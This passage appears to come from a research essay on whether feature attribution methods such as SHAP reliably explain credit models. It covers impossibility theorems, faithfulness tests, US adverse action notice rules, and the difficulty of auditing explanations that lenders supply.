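A user who ignored the attributions and rejected the null hypothesis at random 90 per cent of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. By the theorem, no rule can improve on this trade-off. If an auditor's rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching each model that uses an input, there is also a model that ignores the input and that the rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of wrongly flagging.

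The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training example outside that range is enough. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition. The credit table doesn't meet the assumptions because each of its inputs takes only three values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

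### How two models can share an attribution

The proof starts with a model that has one input. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline. Someone can therefore choose any behaviour near the case and still get the desired attribution by changing the model's outputs elsewhere, which shifts the average. Linearity extends this to models that sum a separate function of each input.

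Suppose two lenders each calculate a score that includes a part based on the size of the loan requested. In the baseline, requests are spread evenly from £0 to £100,000. Each part changes in a straight line between the values shown.

| Loan requested | Lender X's part | Lender Y's part |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £40,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| £50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| £100,000 | 0 | 0 |

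Both parts average 0.3, so an applicant who asks for £50,000 gets an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 from either lender. Asking for £45,000 instead would lower her score by 0.05 at Lender X and raise it by 0.05 at Lender Y. She cannot tell from the +0.2 which lender she is dealing with.

The theorem shows that, for any difference in behaviour a user wants to detect, there are models that differ in that way but have the same attribution. This is stronger than showing that some different models share an attribution, which is unsurprising because any summary of a model leaves something out. Models that behave identically near the case can also have very different attributions.

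Comparing one complete and linear method with another is a weak check. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods meeting the usual conditions tend to produce similar attributions, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients may agree because of the conditions they share. For the narrow question of whether sufficiently small changes to an input matter, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a plain gradient is reliable, while complete and linear methods may not be. The gradient measures the model's sensitivity at the case itself, so it depends only on the model near that case, while the other methods also depend on outputs for baseline cases that may be far away.

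### Simple models and trained networks

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, a defender of SHAP can reply that real models are better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this reply on models so simple that the richness assumption fails. Each model has one input and the form

$$f(x)=ax^n-x$$

where $n$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and $a$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The user looks at the case $x=1$ and uses the sign of the attribution to guess whether the output rises with $x$ there. Let $m$ be the baseline average of $x^n$, which must lie between 1/2 and 1. The proof also takes the baseline average of $x$ to be 0, a condition missing from the statement of the result. Then

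$$\text{attribution}=a(1-m)-1,\qquad \text{slope at the case}=na-1$$

The attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$. That interval always includes the range from 1/2 to 2, and $a$ falls in that range about 29 per cent of the time. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models on average. For example, when $n=2$, $a=1$ and $m=0.75$, the attribution is −0.75 but the slope is +1.

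Bilodeau and colleagues then trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked if the attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

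SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The results for Integrated Gradients also changed with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to choose the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

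These experiments suggest that the theorem is relevant to more than contrived models. They are weaker evidence about lending, because the networks trained on tabular data were small, the software estimated the SHAP values by sampling, and none of the models used boosted trees, which are common in lending.

### A misreading in a clinical-trial study

Published medical research includes an example of reading a zero as "no effect". Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses patient records to simulate lung cancer trials with different eligibility criteria. They measured each criterion's influence on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death between patients who receive a treatment and those who don't. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* identifies their measure as the Shapley value, with the criteria taking the place of a model's inputs.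 Bilodeau and colleagues quote the study as concluding that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

A Shapley value is an average, so large effects can cancel and leave it close to zero. Suppose one of two criteria lowers the hazard ratio by 0.04 when used alone but raises it by 0.04 when added to the other. Its Shapley value is 0, although it changes the hazard ratio both times. Cancellation explains the error better than the theorem does, because the theorem is about inputs that vary over a range, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't.

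The medical conclusion may still be right. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the criteria in simulations doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. Those simulations directly test the effect of relaxing the criteria, so they don't depend on what a Shapley value near zero means.

### Irrelevant inputs that outrank relevant ones

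A separate criticism, based on formal explanations, comes mainly from Huang and Marques-Silva, who argue in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining models. In this line of work, an input is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one formal explanation and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

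Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four equally weighted cases:

| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, fixing the first at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the formal explanation contains only the first input and treats the second as irrelevant. SHAP gives the opposite impression, because it assigns 0 to the first input and +0.25 to the second. Revealing the first input before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and these changes cancel. Completeness still holds, because the two SHAP values add up to 0.25, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75.

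*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the input with the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, is irrelevant. Critics objected that the early examples used only yes-or-no functions, and Huang and Marques-Silva replied with examples that had more values and more classes. Létoffé and colleagues added models with continuous inputs and outputs.

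Whether these attributions are wrong depends on what a reader takes them to mean. In the credit example, the postcode is irrelevant to the approval of the band 1 applicant with one line, but its SHAP value for the decision is −1/18. The value is negative because the lender approves applicants in band 1 less often than average. It misleads only a reader who thinks it measures what guaranteed this approval. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as a mismatch with relevance, so their proofs show that SHAP doesn't measure relevance, but not that relevance is the only kind of importance worth measuring.

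Some researchers defend SHAP by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, which cites discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigour. A different defence comes from the same line of research as the criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems entirely to the quantity that SHAP divides among the inputs, not to Shapley's rule for dividing it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the rule and replaces that quantity with the test of sufficiency behind Létoffé and colleagues' corrected scores. Defending the rule this way means giving up the argument that Shapley's conditions are enough to justify SHAP. In *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier also call the relevance of those conditions to feature attribution debatable.

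It is less clear how often SHAP and relevance disagree in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those from their corrected scores on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that equals 1 when the top inputs match perfectly. Average overlap ranged from 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the irises, but the average was below 0.5 on eight of the datasets.

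### Correlated inputs and retrained models

A lender that retrains its model faces a further problem when inputs are correlated. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so two models can predict about equally well while relying mainly on different ones. Retraining from a different random starting point can then reverse their order in a ranking of overall importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three requirements for such a ranking:

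- Faithful: it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair of inputs.

"Complete" here means only that the ranking has no ties or gaps. This is unrelated to completeness, the guarantee that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline.

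Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can meet all three requirements if retraining can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose income ranks above the debt ratio in one model and below it in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both contradicts one of the models. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

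The theorem applies to any method that ranks inputs and doesn't dispute SHAP's arithmetic. Caraker and colleagues also conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination, in which a neutral input stands in for a protected characteristic, are unreliable when inputs are correlated. That is a good reason not to assume last year's audit describes this year's model. But an auditor examining only the model in use doesn't need a ranking that also fits models the lender never deployed.

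Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. But the average describes what the training process tends to produce, so its ranking may not match the particular model that scored a refused applicant, which is the model she needs to know about.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity together don't let a user infer how a model behaves. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe them as having proved that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

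### When the model is known to be simple

The theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently restricted models. If a model is linear, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the input's weight and $\bar{x}_i$ its baseline average. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide by the difference and recover the weight, unless the applicant is exactly at the average, as band 1 is in the credit example. The postcode part there falls by a steady 0.2 per band, so a chart for an applicant in band 0 would have revealed the weight, but only to someone who already knew that the part was linear.

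In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how simple a model has to be for explanations of its predictions to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

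SHAP is informative by this standard for decision trees with a known depth limit, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one input value with it. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs while fitting almost any pattern on the remaining cases. Models that add a separate part for each input have the same problem if each part can be an arbitrarily deep tree. SHAP recovers each part's contribution to a case exactly, but that contribution reveals little about a complicated part's output at other input values.

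Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless" unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable across similar cases. They proved that a statement of this stability can make gradient explanations informative. An auditor could therefore ask a provider to supply, along with the SHAP chart, a documented limit on tree depth or on how fast the output can change.

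Being informative is a weak requirement, though. They also show that SHAP is informative for models that consist of a known grid of cells, like the credit table, because the attributions reveal the average output. Suppose another lender gives 0.2 for every postcode band and treats credit lines the same way. The band 1 applicant with one line would get the same score and the same SHAP chart from this lender, which ignores postcodes. The chart rules out many models but leaves the question about postcodes unanswered.

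### Repeated queries for a stated question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question before choosing a method to answer it. If no reliable shortcut exists, the user can query the model many times. The applicant needs only two queries, at £50,000 and £45,000, to find out whether a slightly smaller loan would help her.

This is different from asking providers to report more about their attributions. Sarpong and Commey call an attribution reported without its assumptions "an underdetermined quantity". Stating the baseline and method settles what the number means, but Lender X and Lender Y could report identical assumptions and the same +0.2.

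To find out whether the output responds to an input at all, Bilodeau and colleagues sample random values within a chosen range and conclude that it does if any query changes the output. The method never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the input always returns the same output. To calculate how often it detects a real effect, they assume a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. If $p$ inputs vary together over a range of width $\delta$, and the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, the probability of detecting the change with $n$ queries is

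$$1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

If $L=1$, the range is 5 per cent and the output changes by 1 per cent, five queries detect the change 92 per cent of the time with one input. Detecting it 90 per cent of the time takes about 22,000 queries with ten inputs and about 210 million with 20. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case.

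The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the largest change lies well inside the range. If the output changes only when all ten inputs move by nearly the full 5 per cent, each query is about 1,000 times less likely to find the change, and the auditor needs about 22 million queries.

The formula also depends on the limit on how fast the output can change. The outputs of boosted trees and decisions to approve or refuse change in jumps, so the formula doesn't apply to them. In these cases, a run of queries that finds no change doesn't provide a comparable guarantee.

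## Whether faithfulness has a single meaning that can be checked

To check whether an explanation is faithful, an auditor has to compare it with what the model does. Researchers do this in four main ways: they delete the inputs that the explanation names, keep only those inputs, compare a stand-in model's outputs with the original's, or check whether the explanation predicts what happens when inputs change.

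### Four tests of one explanation

The lender refused the applicant in postcode band 2 with two open credit lines, who scored 0.1. Suppose the lender gives her postcode as the explanation. The auditor takes replacement values from an approved applicant in band 0 with one open line.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replaces band 2 with band 0 and leaves the two credit lines | Score 0.5, approved. The refusal depended on the postcode, so the explanation passes |
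| Keeping only the named input | Keeps band 2 and replaces two credit lines with one | Score 0.5, approved. The postcode alone was not enough for a refusal, so the explanation fails |
| Fidelity | Compares the lender's decisions with the rule "approve only band 0" | They agree in six of the nine cases, or 67 per cent |
| Predicting changes | Compares the postcode's SHAP value of −0.2 with the effect of moving her to each band | The score rises by 0.4, 0.2 or 0. The SHAP value is right on average but understates the effect of band 0 |

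The first two results can also be reversed, as with the earlier lender that approves anyone who has a guarantor or lives in band 0. For an applicant with both, the explanation "because of the guarantor" fails the deletion test, since the applicant would still be approved because of the postcode, but it passes when the auditor keeps only the guarantor.

The result of a deletion test also depends on the replacement value. If the auditor had replaced band 2 with band 1, the refused applicant's score would have been 0.3, still a refusal, and the explanation would have failed the test. Some replacements also create cases unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to those may reveal little about how it treats real cases. Madsen and colleagues addressed this in Steerling-8B by training it on text with masked words, so that its training data included missing inputs.

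Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a simple stand-in can have high fidelity, meaning it closely matches a neural network, and still miss what makes the network predict better than simpler models. Several stand-ins predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. If a lender justifies using an opaque model by its accuracy, a high-fidelity stand-in may therefore leave out what makes the model more accurate.

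### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ for a case $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

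Here $s$ is the model's score, $\nu$ the distribution from which the auditor draws each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ the rule for judging the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ the rule for combining the judgements, usually an average.

They rewrote eight published tests in this form. Two check whether attributions track changes in the score, three check whether disturbing the named inputs changes the score, and three check whether the named inputs support the score without the others. Some tests differ in only one choice. For example, one deletes all the named inputs at once, while another deletes them in order of rank and averages the resulting drops in the score.

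A model constructed to show how far the tests can disagree has four yes-or-no inputs and gives a score of 20 when every input is "yes". Three attributions for that score were compared, with the two highest-ranked inputs of each used as its named inputs.

| Named inputs | Score lost when they are deleted (more is better) | Score lost when only they remain (less is better) | Mean squared error in predicting single deletions (less is better) |
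|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 | 28 |

A different explanation ranks first on each of the three tests, and the one that predicts single deletions perfectly ranks last on the other two. The model is ordinary, since changing an input from "no" to "yes" never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these tests check different claims, rather than the same claim with different amounts of error. A list of inputs might mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and nobody can test the list until someone says which. This conclusion explains the reversals well, but it is weaker evidence that researchers share one concept of faithfulness. The framework admits only tests based on a fixed model's outputs, so it can't represent the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's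 internal computation.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

For adverse action notices, the law makes some of these choices. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons and to indicate the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues the regulation, gives more detail in its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

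- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- Listing the key factors behind the applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision.

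The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, but doesn't require any particular one. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. In a model that adds up a separate term for each input, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, so choosing between the two methods means choosing a baseline.

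In the credit example, two cases just pass, both with a score of 0.5. The applicant in band 2 with two open lines falls short of the average of those two cases by 0.2 on each input. Compared with all nine cases, she falls short by 0.2 on the postcode and 0.1 on the credit lines, so the postcode becomes the main reason. An applicant in band 1 with two open lines has no shortfall on the postcode under either method. Her notice would name only the credit lines, although the lender would have approved her if she had been in band 0.

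Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar". This standard is unclear for a model whose inputs interact, because such a model has no separate score for each factor.

The notice duty has survived recent changes to the rules. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew circulars confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation remain intact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes an amendment, in force since 21 July 2026, that removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims based on a practice's unequal effects. According to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026), adopting neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics still counts as intentional discrimination by a lender, and the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unaffected.

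Some states require more. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used in denying a loan. An applicant could check the full list for errors, but it would not show which items affected the decision.

### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons

In 2022 researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of SHAP, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, uses an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, and names the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues showed that the procedure ranks possible notices in the same order as one of their faithfulness tests, and examined whether the law supports the choices in that test.

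They found good support for using an approved applicant as the baseline, preferably one close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. The procedure permits this, but the bank's illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

SHAP's treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the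 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. For example, a penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice. The regulation requires the lender to disclose every principal reason but doesn't say how to rank factors that act together.

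### A benchmark with known answers

Experiments might still show that one attribution method is the most faithful in practice. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods, including Katakam's own, which filters out directions in which the model is rarely sensitive. The benchmark used three artificial datasets with 20 inputs each, only five or six of which affected the outcome, so their true contributions were known.

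Katakam's method ranked the inputs most accurately on all three datasets and gave the least weight to meaningless inputs. On a dataset with linear effects, LIME was slightly better at finding the most important inputs, with a precision of 0.915 against 0.895 for Katakam's method. On a nonlinear dataset, SHAP performed about as well as Katakam's method on the same measure, at 0.515 against 0.514, but it gave 41 per cent of its attribution to meaningless inputs. LIME's average rank correlation with the true contributions fell from 0.70 on the linear dataset to 0.23 on one with interactions.

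Katakam also used two real datasets, on income and credit card default. The inputs' true contributions are unknown in these datasets, so Katakam removed the inputs each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. Integrated Gradients came first on income but fourth on credit card default, where LIME came first. The differences were too small to give any method a meaningful lead.

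The known answers do not fully settle whether an explanation is faithful to the trained network, because they describe the rule that generated the data. On the nonlinear and interaction datasets, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including its random errors, so they probably responded to some of the meaningless inputs. A method that correctly reported this would have scored lower. The retraining test has a similar problem because it measures new models rather than the one that made the decisions.

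### Perfect fidelity with a prohibited input

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can match a model on every case in a population and still mislead. Their proof uses a permitted input $x_1$ and a prohibited input $x_2$ that are always equal in the population. The model $B$ uses the prohibited input, while the explanation $E$ uses the permitted one:

$$B=1\ \text{if}\ x_2\ge 0,\qquad E=1\ \text{if}\ x_1\ge 0$$

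The model and the explanation both give 0 otherwise. They agree on every case that occurs, so the explanation has 100 per cent fidelity without mentioning the prohibited input. Similarly, if everyone in a postcode band in the credit example used the same bank branch, a stand-in could use the branch instead of the postcode and reproduce every real decision.

Permitted inputs don't have to reveal the prohibited one perfectly. Let $L$ be the share of cases on which two models disagree, $E$ the best explanation of any kind and $E_+$ an explanation without prohibited inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani's argument gives

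$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best model without prohibited inputs disagrees with the real model, and $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by restricting explanations of that substitute model to permitted inputs. If the best explanation is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 2 per cent and $\epsilon_A$ is zero, an explanation that hides the prohibited input is wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases.

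Using records of about 32,000 criminal defendants, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend on bail. They then wrote three explanations of it. The explanation that mentioned race and gender had a fidelity of 98.9 per cent, and the two that left them out had 97.3 and 98.2 per cent. An auditor who required only 97 per cent fidelity would have accepted all three.

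The theorem counts only against tests of faithfulness that measure agreement on a population. An auditor can still make $B$ and $E$ differ by changing the prohibited input while holding the permitted one fixed. The US notice rule also forbids the substitution. In its notes on sample forms, the CFPB says that a lender can't tick the closest listed reason if that wasn't the factor it used, so naming the branch would be false if the model used the postcode.

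If the model did use the branch, an explanation that names it would be faithful, but the lender might still be using the branch as a proxy for something prohibited. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as such proxies.

### How much a simple explanation must get wrong

A more general argument holds that any explanation simpler than its model must disagree with it somewhere. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma* uses it to criticise regulators, including the drafters of the AI Act, for assuming that powerful systems can have faithful and simple explanations. The theorem comes from Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler model $g$ that imitates the original $f$, and measures the complexity $K$ of each by the length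 of the shortest program that computes it. For some constant $c$,

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\ne g(x)\ \text{for at least one input } x$$

If $f$ and $g$ agreed on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be as complex as assumed.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, which may never occur. It doesn't support Rao's further claim that the average error must be above zero for any population, even one that covers only some of the possible inputs. A model could apply a simple rule to every real applicant and give arbitrary answers from a long list for impossible ones. The simple rule would then explain the model perfectly for the whole population, however complex the model was. Even if every possible input occurs, the average error may be tiny.

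Rao says that if a model's yes-or-no outputs are random, an explanation must be wrong in at least a quarter of cases unless it is nearly as long as the full list of outputs. That is too strong, because an explanation that listed 60 per cent of the outputs, with guesses for the rest, would be wrong in only about 20 per cent of cases. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the list, which for a model with many inputs would include anything a person could read. But the outputs of a model trained to predict repayment follow learned patterns, and a short explanation may capture most of them.

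The theorem also doesn't apply to an explanation that makes a narrower claim. A formal explanation can be both simple and entirely true because it isn't meant to reproduce every decision. Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't require a simple copy that matches the model on every input either.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a related limit that takes account of the cases a system meets. Leaving out small terms, and averaging over those cases,

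$$\text{prediction error}+\text{length of explanation}\ \ge\ \text{complexity of the correct output given the input}$$

The explanation here must determine all of the system's behaviour, so a system that writes long texts well needs a long explanation. A loan decision has only two possible outputs, so the right-hand side of the inequality never exceeds a small constant, and the inequality sets no useful minimum length for an explanation of a credit model.

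An auditor therefore has to measure how often an explanation is wrong for real applicants, and an overall average can hide errors in the cases that matter. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be faithful on average but wrong for the cases that share the values it names, although in its experiments a low average error was usually a reliable sign that the explanation held for those cases too. In the credit example, the rule "approve applicants with exactly one open line" has a fidelity of 89 per cent overall but 67 per cent among applicants with two open lines.

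The measurement can also go out of date. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest change in the population can expose errors that were rare before. If the share of applicants in band 0 with two open lines grew from one ninth to one third, the rule's fidelity would fall from 89 to 67 per cent without any change to the model.

### What an audit report has to state

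"The explanation is faithful" becomes a claim that someone else can check if the audit report states:

- what the explanation claims, for instance that the decision depends on the named inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it
- which version of the model the auditor tested, and whether the test used the score or the decision
- which inputs the auditor changed, what replaced them, and why those replacements suit the purpose of the explanation
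- how the auditor judged and combined the results, with a pass mark set in advance and separate results for the groups that matter
- which population and period the result covers, and what change would require a new test

For the credit model, a report could state that setting the number of open credit lines to one, while leaving the postcode unchanged, turns all five refusals into approvals. Five queries would confirm this, but they would not show whether the postcode also mattered.

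## Whether an auditor can verify an explanation the provider supplies

The lender in the credit example could give an auditor two different SHAP reports on the same approval, and the attributions in both would add up exactly. The applicant lives in band 1, has one open credit line and scores 0.7. With the nine-case baseline, her postcode gets 0 and her credit line gets +0.3. The lender could instead compare her with one reference applicant, who lives in band 0 and has no open lines. The reference applicant scores 0.4, the same as the average of the nine cases, so the attributions must again sum to 0.3.

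| Baseline | Baseline output | Postcode | Credit line | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | 0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| One applicant in band 0 with no open lines | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| One applicant in band 2 with no open lines | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.7 |

Completeness holds in every row, but the postcode's contribution can be negative, zero or positive. An auditor who knows only the two outputs, 0.7 and 0.4, can't tell whether the lender used the nine cases or the applicant in band 0.

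Both baselines are defensible. The nine cases show how the applicant differs from the average. The reference applicant in band 0 falls just short of the threshold of 0.45, so the comparison helps explain why the lender approved one person and refused the other. A lender that would rather not draw attention to postcodes can therefore justify using the nine cases.

If the lender names its baseline, an auditor with query access can repeat the calculation. With the reference applicant in band 0, this takes four queries, one for each of the two applicants and one for each way of combining one person's postcode with the other's credit lines. The two combinations score 0.2 and 0.9. With 20 inputs and a single reference applicant, exact SHAP values take about a million queries per person, or 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. With a baseline of 1,000 past applicants, they take about 12 days per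 person. Estimating the values is faster, but the auditor can't easily tell a small discrepancy from sampling error.

Repeating the calculation confirms only that the attributions follow from the chosen baseline. The auditor can ask for attributions under several baselines to see how much they change, or fix one baseline before the lender computes anything.

### Comparing explanations with decisions

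Researchers have shown that providers can shape explanations in their own favour without changing their decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders can detect unreliable explanations by pooling the ones they receive. The auditor might be a regulator, or a group of applicants who compare the explanations they were given. The auditor sees the decision and explanation for each applicant in a random sample, but can't choose the cases or look inside the model.

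They define a local explanation as a pair: a region $R_x$ of cases around the applicant $x$, and a simple rule $g_x$ that is meant to match the model $f$ within that region. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses an error threshold $\gamma$, such as 10 per cent. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss at or above it:

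$$L_\gamma=\Pr\bigl[L(x)\ge\gamma\bigr]$$

A third quantity, locality, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. The authors write it as $\lambda$.

Suppose the lender correctly tells applicants with one open line that it approves everyone with one line, and those with no lines that it refuses everyone with none. It tells the two refused applicants with two lines that it refuses everyone with two lines, which is wrong for band 0, a third of that region. The approved applicant with two lines, who is in band 0, gets a correct explanation that covers only her own case. If the nine cases are equally weighted and the threshold is 10 per cent, two of the nine explanations are unacceptable, so the explainability loss is 22 per cent. The locality is one ninth. A group of 90 applicants would include about ten from each case, so they would soon notice that the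 lender approves some people with two lines.

This becomes much harder when the regions are small, because the auditor can judge a rule only by seeing other people to whom it applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, whatever method the auditor uses, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate of the explainability loss will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of applicants in the sample is at most

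$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of the errors the auditor will tolerate in the threshold and in the final share, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The proof uses randomly constructed models for which a handful of people in a region gives no information about whether the explanations are good or bad. The proof requires at least one continuous input, so it doesn't cover the credit table.

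They also proved an upper bound. One auditing method, which uses half of the sample to check the explanations given to the other half, succeeds with a sample of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

applicants, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The tolerance $\epsilon_1$ applies to the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ to the final share. When the regions are small, both bounds grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so regions a tenth of the size require about ten times as many applicants.

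The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs $d$ grows. In one constructed example, the population lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a person on the outer sphere, an explanation that draws a straight boundary inside a ball must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is one person in 19,683 with 10 inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20. At 20 inputs, even a sample of every adult in the EU would probably contain nobody else in the region.

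Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model are "never" able to guarantee that it deserves trust, which goes further than their evidence about lending. They did not measure locality on credit data, and they accept that auditors can check Anchors explanations when a table has few columns. Their lower bound also describes the worst case for each auditor, so many real models may be easier to check.

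The framework excludes SHAP because a SHAP chart gives the auditor neither a region nor a rule to test. Formal explanations fit the definition because the region is everyone who shares the values listed in the explanation, and the rule is that they all get the same decision. A single exception would disprove the explanation, but if it lists an exact income, the sample may contain nobody else with that income.

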